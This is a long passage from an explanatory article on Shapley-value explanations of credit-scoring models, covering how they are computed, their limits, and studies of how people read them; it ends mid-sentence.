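SHAP has divided the 0.3 equally, and its column doesn't show that the two features interact. A second model with no pair term that gave this applicant 1.25 for card use and 0.95 for the missed payment would have the same SHAP values. But the two models can give different predictions for a similar applicant. Suppose again that 10% of borrowers recently missed a payment, and take someone with the same card use and income who didn't. Because each term must average zero, the first model gives this person about −0.09 for having no missed payment and −0.03 for the pair. The total is −1.42, or a default probability of 19%. The second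 model gives −0.11 for having no missed payment and has no pair term, so the total is −1.26, or 22%. A lender with a 20% cut-off would approve this person using the first model and refuse them using the second.

SHAP also shows only one point on each curve. Unlike the EBM's tables, the SHAP value of 1.25 doesn't show what would happen at 30% card use, so a loan officer would have to query the model again or use a counterfactual explanation tool.

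### Why this formula?

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue for Shapley values by listing three properties that an explanation should have. They consider explanations that add up one number for each known feature, a class that includes LIME's, and prove that only Shapley values have all three properties:

- **Local accuracy.** The numbers add up to the model's actual output for the case.
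- **Missingness.** A feature that is missing from the case gets zero.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's number doesn't fall.

Local accuracy rules out LIME with the medium or wide kernel in the example above, because its totals were −0.22 and −0.28.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) show in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* that an older method for trees violates consistency. Suppose a tree gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 to everyone else, and that all four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The average score is 20. The older method follows a patient down the tree and credits the feature at each split with the change in the average. If the tree splits on fever first, a patient with both symptoms gets 20 for fever and 40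 for cough. Now suppose a second tree adds 10 points for everyone with a cough, and so splits on cough first. Cough matters more than before, but its credit falls to 25, while fever's rises to 40. SHAP gives each symptom 30 in the first tree. In the second, it gives cough 35 and fever 30.

Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people online to divide the 60 points in the first tree between fever and cough. An equal split was the most common answer. This result suggests that the Shapley division is natural when two causes play identical roles, but it is weak evidence for cases like the applicant's, where card use also matters more on its own.

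The proof that Shapley values are unique applies only once someone has decided how to fill in the missing features. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) by averaging over people who resemble the applicant in the known features. If card use is known, they average over other heavy card users, who miss payments more often, so card use gets some of the credit for the effect of missed payments. This average is difficult to compute, so in practice they assume the features are independent, and the software fills in missing values from the whole reference population. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) confirms that KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, does this by default. An older approach was to train a new model for every subset of the features.

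The reference population also sets the starting point. If the lender used only borrowers it had approved, whose average might be −2.6, the SHAP values would have to add up to 2.4 instead of 2.0. Both totals are valid because they measure the applicant's difference from two separate groups.

### KernelSHAP

M features form 2^M coalitions, so three features form eight and 20 form about a million. With 300 features there are about 2 × 10^90, too many for any computer to evaluate. Each coalition may also require averaging the model's predictions over hundreds of borrowers from the reference population.

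In a linear model with independent features, each feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the coefficient for income is −0.00001 and the average income is 25,000, the applicant's income of 45,000 has a SHAP value of −0.2.

For other models, KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of coalitions. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the coefficients of a particular weighted linear regression. The software describes each coalition by a row of ones and zeros, finds its value by querying the model, and fits the regression to these rows, as LIME does. But the weights come from a fixed formula instead of a kernel width that the user chooses:

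weight = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

Here s is the number of known features and C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014. Coalitions with almost no features or almost all of them get the largest weights because they show most clearly what a single feature adds. The formula gives infinite weight to the coalitions with no features and with all of them, so the software forces the regression to match both exactly. The values therefore add up even when the software samples only some of the other coalitions.

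SHAP values that add up exactly can still be wrong individually. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) compared KernelSHAP with exact values for text classifiers with 5,000 features. Across four collections of texts, the largest error in a typical explanation was between 10% and 43% of the text's largest SHAP value. Credit models have fewer features, so their errors may be smaller. But if KernelSHAP gives card use 1.25 and a missed payment 1.20, a bank should run it again with a larger sample before telling anyone which factor ranked higher.

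### TreeSHAP

A bank that built its own boosted trees can avoid this sampling error by using TreeSHAP, a method introduced by Lundberg and colleagues that uses the structure of the trees to compute SHAP values exactly.

Suppose one tree splits first on card use. Four in five borrowers use no more than 80% of their limit, and the tree gives them −0.1. Among the rest, it gives +0.6 to the quarter who recently missed a payment and +0.2 to the others. When TreeSHAP knows a feature, it follows the applicant's branch. When it doesn't, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training borrowers who went each way:

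| Known features | Calculation | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2) + 0.8 × (−0.1) | −0.02 |
| Card use | 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Missed payment | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × (−0.1) | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Card use adds 0.32 if it comes first and 0.56 if it comes second, so it is credited with the average, 0.44. The missed payment adds 0.06 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, for an average of 0.18. The model's log-odds are a sum over trees, so the software can calculate these averages for each tree separately and add them up.

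Going through the coalitions one by one, as in this table, would still take too long with many features. TreeSHAP goes through each tree once and tracks the proportion of coalitions of each size that would reach each final group. This reduces the computing time from the order of T × L × 2^M to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of final groups in a tree, and D is the maximum depth. For 500 trees with eight groups and a depth of three, the second expression is 36,000, however many features the lender has. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth ten, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

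This version of TreeSHAP is called path-dependent because it takes the shares from the paths through the tree. Another version, described in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), fills in missing features from a separate background dataset and averages the predictions. It can be slower, but it lets the bank choose the reference population. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, say that the path-dependent version is the most widely used, although it can explain two equivalent trees differently. For example, another tree could make the same predictions as the one above but split on missed payments first. If 10% of all borrowers recently missed a payment, that tree would give about 0.31 to card use and 0.32 to the missed payment.

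TreeSHAP can also recover the interaction that ordinary SHAP values hide. For two features, the interaction within a coalition is

Δ = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

with the coalition's other features known in all four terms. For the applicant's card use and missed payment, this is 0.0 + 1.1 + 1.4 − 2.2 = 0.3, and it is also 0.3 when income is known. Lundberg and colleagues average Δ over the coalitions, assign half of the result to each feature, and subtract these halves from the SHAP values. This leaves 1.1 for card use, 0.8 for the missed payment and 0.3 for the pair, the same as the EBM's terms. With hundreds of features, however, there would be far too many pairs to read, and the result would still describe only one applicant.

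### Recent work on Shapley explanations

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 makes these calculations faster. Wettenstein and colleagues use the fact that a Shapley value is a feature's average contribution as p, the probability that each other feature is known, goes from 0 to 1. If the missed payment is known with probability p, the applicant's card use adds 1.1 + 0.3p on average. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, this is 1.25, the SHAP value. For trees, the software needs to evaluate such an expression at only eight fixed values of p to be as precise as the computer's arithmetic allows.

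In their tests on a CPU, this was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP for ordinary SHAP values, and 3.8 to 58 times as fast for pairs of features. XGBoost's developers have accepted the CPU code for the release after version 3.2.0, and the commands stay the same. The shap package calls XGBoost's code for path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models, so many banks could get the faster version with an ordinary software update. The new code computes the same quantity, so it doesn't change which branches or borrowers stand in for a missing feature.

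For black boxes that aren't trees, researchers are trying to get more accuracy from each query. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for combinations of features to KernelSHAP's regression and reports that this makes the SHAP values more accurate. It also explains why the established practice of evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement (all the other features) works so well.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea, because Shapley values depend only on the difference between each coalition and its complement. For example, the coalition with card use alone has a value of −1.1 and its complement has −1.6, a difference of 0.5. The other three coalitions that contain card use differ from their complements by 0.1, 2.4 and 2.0. Weighting the four differences by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 gives 1.25 again.

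ShapleyOG also chooses coalitions as it runs, estimating after each round which pair would most reduce the remaining uncertainty and evaluating that pair next. Most other methods fix their sampling plan in advance. Choosing pairs this way takes computing time, so it is worthwhile only when queries are slow. Rundel and colleagues found that ShapleyOG beat the best fixed-plan methods when evaluating one coalition took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. A supplier's model that a bank reaches over the internet could easily be that slow.

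Other researchers are extending SHAP to larger combinations of features. An interaction index generalises Δ to three or more features by subtracting the effects already attributed to smaller combinations. This could help a lender find three-way combinations that its boosted trees use but its EBM lacks. Wettenstein and colleagues' method can compute these indices directly for trees.

For other black boxes, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proposes ProxySHAP. It queries the black box on a sample of coalitions, trains boosted trees to imitate the results, and computes the interactions in those trees exactly. It can then estimate and correct for the difference between the trees and the black box. Across 54 datasets, including tables, images and text, it had lower errors than the previous best methods.

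Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for models with fewer than 30 features. For models with more, they recommend it only when the number of sampled coalitions is much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of features and k is the size of the largest combination. To study combinations of three among 300 features, a lender would need far more than 90,000 coalitions. Without the correction, the lender finds interactions in the imitation trees that may not exist in the black box. It should therefore check any promising interaction by querying the black box directly, or by testing whether adding the combination to its EBM improves the predictions.

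## When do explanations of a black-box model mislead?

A correctly calculated explanation can still give a loan officer the wrong idea of the model. SHAP may assign importance to a column that the model never uses, or give a feature the same value in two models whose predictions would move in opposite directions if the applicant paid off some debt. Explanations can also change from one run to the next, and two methods can rank the same applicant's features differently.

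### Two columns with the same information

Suppose a model starts from log-odds of −2.2, adds 1.1 for an applicant's heavy card use, and uses no other feature. The lender's data also contains an exact copy of the card-use column, but the model doesn't use the copy. To compute SHAP values, the software needs the model's average output given only the copy's value, which it can calculate in two ways.

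The interventional version fills in card use from randomly chosen borrowers, regardless of the copy's value, so the average stays at −2.2. The conditional version averages only over borrowers who match the applicant on the known features. Every borrower whose copy is 90% also has card use of 90%, so the average is −1.1.

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.2 | −2.2 |
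| Card use | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Copy | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| Both | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| **SHAP value of card use** | **1.1** | **0.55** |
| **SHAP value of the copy** | **0** | **0.55** |

In the conditional version, whichever column comes first adds the full 1.1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.55.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) work through a similar example and argue that the copy should get a SHAP value of zero. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relationships among real borrowers' characteristics, and changing only the copy would not change the score. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used the interventional version only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is the right quantity and that supposed improvements to it make SHAP worse.

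*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) finds serious problems with both versions. The interventional version queries the model about borrowers who can't exist. For example, an applicant using 90% of a 5,000 limit owes 4,500. If card use, limit and balance are separate columns, the software may keep this applicant's card use and limit but insert another borrower's balance of 12,000. The result then includes predictions that may be meaningless, as with partial dependence.

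The interventional version also depends on which of two identical columns the model reads. If one model read card use and another read the copy, they would give every real borrower the same score, but the explanations would attribute that score to different columns.

The conditional version avoids impossible borrowers, but the analyst has to estimate how the features vary together for every possible set of known features. The result also depends on which columns the analyst includes. With the full model from the previous section, card use had a SHAP value of 1.25 and the missed payment 0.95. Suppose the analyst adds the copy of the card-use column, which doesn't change any prediction. The missed payment comes before both card-use columns in a third of the orderings, where it adds 0.8, and after at least one of them in the rest, where it adds 1.1. Its average rises to 1.0. The two card-use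 columns get 0.6 each, so the missed payment becomes the top feature. The total for card use also falls, from 1.25 to 1.2.

Conditional SHAP values can attribute part of a prediction to a column the model doesn't use, which some researchers consider an advantage. Suppose a model doesn't use an applicant's sex but does use a column that almost perfectly reveals it. The interventional SHAP value for sex would be zero, but the conditional value would not, which could alert the lender to the proxy.

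The interventional version is therefore better for finding out which inputs the model uses, and the conditional version for finding out what information its scores carry. A bank should record which one it used. Path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't fit neatly into either group. Kumar and colleagues class it as conditional, but it assigns zero to any column that no tree splits on, so the copy would get zero.

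When columns clearly overlap, the analyst can treat them as one feature. Card use and its copy then get a combined 1.25 in both versions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports grouping with a proof that, when even one group of features is correlated, numbers for groups can represent some very simple functions that separate numbers for each feature can't. Someone still has to choose the groups, as with an EBM.

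An attribution can also be faithful to the model and still suggest something false about borrowers. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) points out that popular methods systematically assign importance to features that have no relationship with the outcome. Suppose default depends on regular pay, but the lender records only total pay and bonuses. A good model would subtract the bonus from the total. SHAP would correctly show that, for a given total, a larger bonus raises the predicted risk. A credit officer might wrongly conclude that people with large bonuses default more often.

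### Different answers from the same method

KernelSHAP compares the applicant with a sample of past borrowers, so its values depend on which borrowers are sampled. Suppose 10% of all borrowers recently missed a payment, and that in a model without pair terms a missed payment contributes 0.8 more than the average. A sample of 100 borrowers will typically include about ten who missed a payment, but roughly a quarter of samples will have fewer than seven or more than 13. With seven, the SHAP value of the applicant's missed payment is 0.83, and with 13 it is 0.77, which is enough of a difference to change the order of two features with similar values.

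Fixing the random seed (the number that determines the software's random draws) makes the software return the same values every time. This helps a bank reproduce an explanation later, but it also hides the sampling error. Repeating the calculation with several seeds is better because it shows how much the values vary. Quadrupling the sample size halves this variation.

Larger samples don't reduce differences caused by the settings. In the earlier LIME example, the number for card use ranged from 1.25 to 1.40 depending on the kernel width, even without sampling error.

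Explanations can also change because the model has changed. Suppose a lender's data includes a card-use feature and a copy of it. If the lender retrains its boosted trees with a new seed, they may split on the copy where they previously split on the original. Accuracy would stay the same and the explanations would differ, but each could correctly describe its own model. To find the source of a change, an analyst can first rerun the explainer on the same model, then retrain the model several times and explain each version with the same settings. If the main reason for a refusal changes only with retraining, a better explainer won't make it stable.

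### Different answers from different methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most compared the top features, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. They didn't compare the values directly because LIME and SHAP values measure different things.

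The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method's top three features for an applicant are card use (raises risk), missed payment (raises) and income (lowers). Another method's are missed payment (raises), card use (raises) and age of the account (lowers). Four of the measures compare such lists:

| Measure | What has to match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Feature | 2/3 |
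| Sign agreement | Feature and direction | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Feature and position | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Feature, direction and position | 0 |

The other two measures compare how the methods order a chosen set of features. One is rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, the rates at which a model's output changes as each feature changes. They used German records of 1,000 loan applicants (20 features) and American records of 4,937 criminal defendants (seven features), as well as text and images. They either drew enough samples for the explanations to stabilize or drew far more than earlier work recommended, so sampling error can't account for much of the disagreement.

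For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in some cases, meaning that features ranked higher by one method tended to be ranked lower by the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, possibly because it has more features. Disagreement was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. In text, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were large patches of the picture.

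Explanation methods can disagree and all be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose a logistic regression has a coefficient of −0.00001 for income, the average income is 25,000, and an applicant earns 20,000. The gradient is −0.00001, which is negative because more income lowers the risk. Multiplying the gradient by the input, another common method, gives −0.2. The SHAP value has the opposite sign, at +0.05, because this applicant earns less than average. In the experiments, the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input were among the pairs that consistently disagreed.

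People who use these methods don't seem to have a good way to choose between them. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the same prediction. In 68% of responses, participants thought the two mostly or completely disagreed. When asked how they would resolve disagreements, participants gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or no method at all in 86% of responses. They chose KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it, but this isn't evidence that it was right.

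*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explainers agree more about it. This could be useful if it makes the model simpler, but agreement alone doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. For example, LIME and SHAP might both change an applicant's card use without changing the card balance, so both explanations would be based on the same impossible borrowers.

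### Why a SHAP value doesn't show what to change

A loan officer who sees a SHAP value of +1.1 for card use may tell the applicant that paying down the card would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP values alone can't support such advice.

Consider two models that use only card use. Both have an average output of −2.2 and give −1.1 to an applicant at 90%, so the SHAP value of card use is +1.1 in both. But they give different scores to people with slightly higher or lower card use:

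| Card use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| 90% | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 100% | −0.9 | −1.3 |

Paying the card down to 80% lowers the predicted risk in model A and raises it in model B. The models' outputs at other levels of card use can offset these differences, so both averages stay at −2.2.

The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

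The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the reference population lies outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Boosted trees produce steps instead of sloping lines, so the theorem doesn't formally cover them, but one could build models A and B out of steps too.

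Suppose a user wants to tell from the attributions whether the prediction rises or falls as card use increases. Specificity is the probability of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity is the probability of recognising a falling one, each for the model that is hardest to recognise. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

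Because this is a worst-case result and real models might be easier to interpret, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on five standard tabular datasets, one of them about credit approvals, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and chose 20 test cases. For each case, they moved a feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and checked whether its attribution predicted which direction would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing in almost all experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but in other cases they also failed to beat guessing.

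People use SHAP to measure the effect of a small change, though its defenders could fairly reply that it was only meant to measure an applicant's difference from an average. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

A single bar in an explainable boosting machine's (EBM's) chart also doesn't show what changing an input would do. To find out, the lender has to read the rest of the curve or, with a black box, query the model directly.

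More queries can show whether the model is sensitive to a feature at all. Suppose the model's output can't change faster than some maximum slope, L. The probability of detecting an effect of at least ε when one feature varies over a range of δ is then

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where n is the number of queries. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance of detecting the effect. The number rises quickly when several features vary together, to about 20,000 queries for ten features. The output of boosted trees jumps, so it has no maximum slope. But if the lender owns the trees, it can list the values where they split and query once between each pair of neighbouring values, which covers every possible output for that feature.

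The lender can rule out model B if it has constrained its model so that predicted risk never falls as card use rises. The lender then knows from the constraint, not from SHAP, that paying down the card won't raise the predicted risk.

SHAP can still help choose which features to investigate. Schwartz and colleagues used it to pick the features for their small EBMs. This use is fairly safe because they then measured the accuracy of the finished models. If SHAP had ranked a useless feature highly, the accuracy figures could have shown that it didn't improve the EBM.

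### Features that couldn't have changed the decision

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that Shapley values can misrepresent which features matter to a decision. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no inputs, there are functions for which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one.

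Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has heavy card use or a recent missed payment. Half of all borrowers have heavy card use and half, independently, have a recent missed payment, so the lender refuses 75% of them. One applicant has heavy card use but no missed payment. Heavy card use guarantees a refusal by itself, so the clean payment record is irrelevant by this definition. But SHAP gives card use +37.5 percentage points and the clean record −12.5, which add up to the 25-point difference between the overall refusal rate of 75% and this applicant's 100%.

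The −12.5 may be correct, since a clean record does make refusal less likely for someone whose card use is unknown. But the clean record made no difference to this applicant, and an explanation that presented it as a factor in the decision could mislead them.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that Shapley values go wrong because they count some sets of features that should not count, and concludes that any explanation tool based on them is fundamentally flawed. That conclusion is too strong. The proofs show that Shapley values mislead for some functions, but not how often this happens in credit models, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* itself calls for research on how common such functions are. The objection also depends on accepting its definition of relevance. Still, it shows that a lender that wants to know which facts were enough for a refusal should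 search for those facts directly. Anchors, which are rules that almost always lead to the same decision, come closer to doing this than SHAP values do.

### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) studied whether counterfactual explanations, LIME or anchors could prove that an applicant was refused by mistake. The paper counts a refusal as a mistake if the lender would have approved the applicant had it known the true default rate of people with the same features. If the model predicts a default rate of 45% and the true rate is 15%, a lender with a 20% cut-off has made the wrong decision by its own standard.

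An applicant can compare an explanation with common sense. Suppose LIME shows that the predicted risk falls as card use rises, which seems backwards. If common sense is right and LIME fits the model closely enough, the model must be wrong somewhere near the applicant. But the error could be at 97% card use, while the prediction for the applicant, at 90%, is accurate. Or the model might predict a 45% risk when the true risk is 35%, and the lender should refuse the loan at either level.

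Counterfactual explanations have a similar problem. Suppose the lender would have approved the applicant if they had used 89% of their credit card limit instead of 90%. If two people this similar should get the same decision, the model has treated one of them wrongly, but the mistake might be approving the one at 89% rather than rejecting the one at 90%.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if the applicant's common-sense rule is correct, these explanations can show only that an error exists somewhere nearby. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes the result more broadly, as showing that people can't use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether a decision was wrong. The proofs cover three methods combined with three rules of thumb. The researchers expect the conclusion to hold for other methods but don't prove it.

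*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) quotes an influential, more optimistic argument from 2017 that counterfactuals can help people contest decisions by identifying the key variables. The two views are partly compatible. If an explanation attributes much of a decision to a missed payment, the applicant knows which record to check, even though the explanation can't show that the record is wrong.

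Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One is evidence that an input was wrong. If the missed payment was the bank's own error, correcting it lowers the applicant's log-odds of default to −1.42, a probability of 19%, and the lender should approve the loan. The lender could object only by questioning the model it relies on.

Another kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains ten models by the same process, with different seeds and other reasonable choices, and seven refuse the applicant while three approve. Whichever decision is right, at least three of the ten models are wrong. If the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used, the estimated chance that its decision was wrong is at least 30%, though an estimate from only ten models is rough. All ten would probably refuse an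 applicant at 45%, so this evidence is more likely to help someone close to the 20% cut-off.

The applicant might also have important information that the model doesn't use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. No explanation of the model could reveal this, and the lender would have to judge how much it lowers the risk.

A model's owner can also make post-hoc explanations look harmless. This weakens them as evidence in a dispute, because the owner usually supplies them and has an interest in the outcome.

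### Testing an explanation

An analyst can test an explainer on a model that people can already read, for example by running KernelSHAP on an EBM as if it were a black box and comparing the results with the EBM's own terms. This can reveal a bad setting or too small a sample. But an explainer that works on an EBM could still fail on boosted trees that combine four features. Krishna and colleagues point out that the correct explanation is usually unknown for the black boxes that people need to explain.

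An analyst using LIME can check how well the simple model fits the altered copies, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest. In the earlier example with the medium kernel, the typical weighted error was about 0.06 on the log-odds scale, which is small compared with the 1.32 for card use. A large error would be a good reason to reject the explanation, but a small error shows only that the simple model fits those copies, some of which may describe impossible borrowers.

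Deletion tests change the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the prediction moves as expected. Replacing the applicant's card use with a value that contributes nothing lowers the log-odds by 1.4, and doing the same with the missed payment lowers them by 1.1, which supports SHAP's ranking of the two. But the test replaces feature values much as SHAP does, so it can share SHAP's errors when features are correlated.

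Another test, called Remove and Retrain, deletes the top-ranked features from the data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls. It avoids querying a model about cases unlike its training data, but it can give the wrong answer when columns contain overlapping information. Suppose the data has two identical columns for card use, the original model uses only one of them, and an explanation correctly ranks that column first. After the analyst deletes it, the new model learns the same pattern from the copy and loses no accuracy. The test would then suggest that the deleted column was unimportant, even though the original model relied on nothing else. A bank also can't run this test on a supplier's model that it can't retrain.

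The best way to check an explanation of a decision about one applicant is often to turn it into a specific prediction and test that on the model. If the explanation implies that the bank would have approved the loan had the applicant used 30% of their card limit, the bank can enter 30% and see whether the model approves it.

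## Do the people who use the tools read them correctly?

Many users misread the tools, even when they build models for a living. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave data scientists charts from either InterpretML or the shap package. Few could say what the scores on the charts measured, and most still rated the model as ready for deployment.

### Data scientists and their charts

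The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built these problems into census data on income and watched 11 data scientists explore it. Six used InterpretML's additive model and five used SHAP with boosted trees. The two models were almost equally accurate.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
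|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed age to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Split one employer type into "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" | 1 of 11 |
| Overlapping columns | Included education in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bands | Cut weekly working hours into four wide bands | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | Asked if a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
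| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model by looking at 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

The scoring was generous, because any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. The question about old data also nearly pointed out the problem, so the 10 of 11 is less impressive than it looks. The false ages produced a spike in predicted income at 38, which the charts showed clearly. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

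Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it no less ready for deployment. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model's readiness as high, 14% as neutral and 18% as low.

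Most people who gave high ratings relied on intuition from past projects. Others accepted the charts at face value and made up reasons for what they saw. One participant thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit. A bank's approval committee could easily do the same with a curve for card use.

Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for the curve of a single feature. About half did not understand the axes at all, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions. The invented applicant's +0.8 for a missed payment multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2, but a loan officer who made this mistake might read it as an 80% chance of default.

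People who saw InterpretML's charts read them more accurately and with less effort than people who saw SHAP's. They were also more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong. This is some evidence in favour of additive models, but the two groups saw different charts of different models, so chart design may explain part of the gap. Three of the researchers also helped create InterpretML.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

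People may like an explanation but be unable to predict what the model will do, and those who can predict it may still make no better decisions with it and fail to notice its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured several of these outcomes separately in four online experiments with 3,800 people.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some participants also saw the model's coefficients, such as 350,000 dollars for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same features for each apartment and, with one exception, the same predictions. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

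In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate, because on ordinary apartments the model was better than they were.

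The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced this apartment because the model adds the same amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who saw the model as a black box. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

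The difference disappeared in a third experiment, in which people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and returned in the fourth, which dropped that step. When the researchers warned people that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, people corrected the model more, and those who saw the coefficients no longer did significantly worse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself.

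These participants were not property experts, and an experienced loan officer might notice more. But a neat list of contributions could distract a loan officer too, who might then miss an income entered as 45,000 a month instead of 45,000 a year. The experiments support using readable models when people need to predict what a model will do, such as when a developer is looking for cases where it will fail. They don't show that a loan officer using the same model will notice when it fails.

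### Do explanations improve decisions?

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people, most with little lending experience, to accept or reject eight loan applications each. One group worked without AI, and another saw a model's predictions without explanations. The other four groups saw the predictions with one type of explanation each: similar past cases, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals.

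Neither feature attributions (p = 0.035) nor counterfactuals (p = 0.015) significantly improved people's accuracy at the threshold of 0.01, which the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. In an unplanned later analysis, counterfactuals did improve accuracy, apparently more when the model was wrong than when it was right. That would mean they help people catch the model's errors, but a new experiment would have to confirm it.

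Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions, so the explanation that people find easiest may not be the one that helps them most. This is a reason to be cautious about studies of preference. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), for example, participants read 32 loan decisions and chose which of two pieces of feedback would be more useful to the customer. Their choices can help a bank write a letter that people like, but they can't show that the customer understood the decision.

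In Cau and Spano's experiment, the model's displayed confidence had a much clearer effect on participants than any explanation did. When the confidence was high, the odds that participants followed the prediction were about 3.4 times as large. A bank that displays a confidence score should therefore check that the score is accurate before it works on the design of the explanation.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, studied conditions closer to those in a bank. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases included card payments from a real fraud-detection system and two sets of credit data. Reviewers saw the model's score, either alone or with the four largest SHAP values and a short sentence about each. The researchers compared eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in missing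 features.

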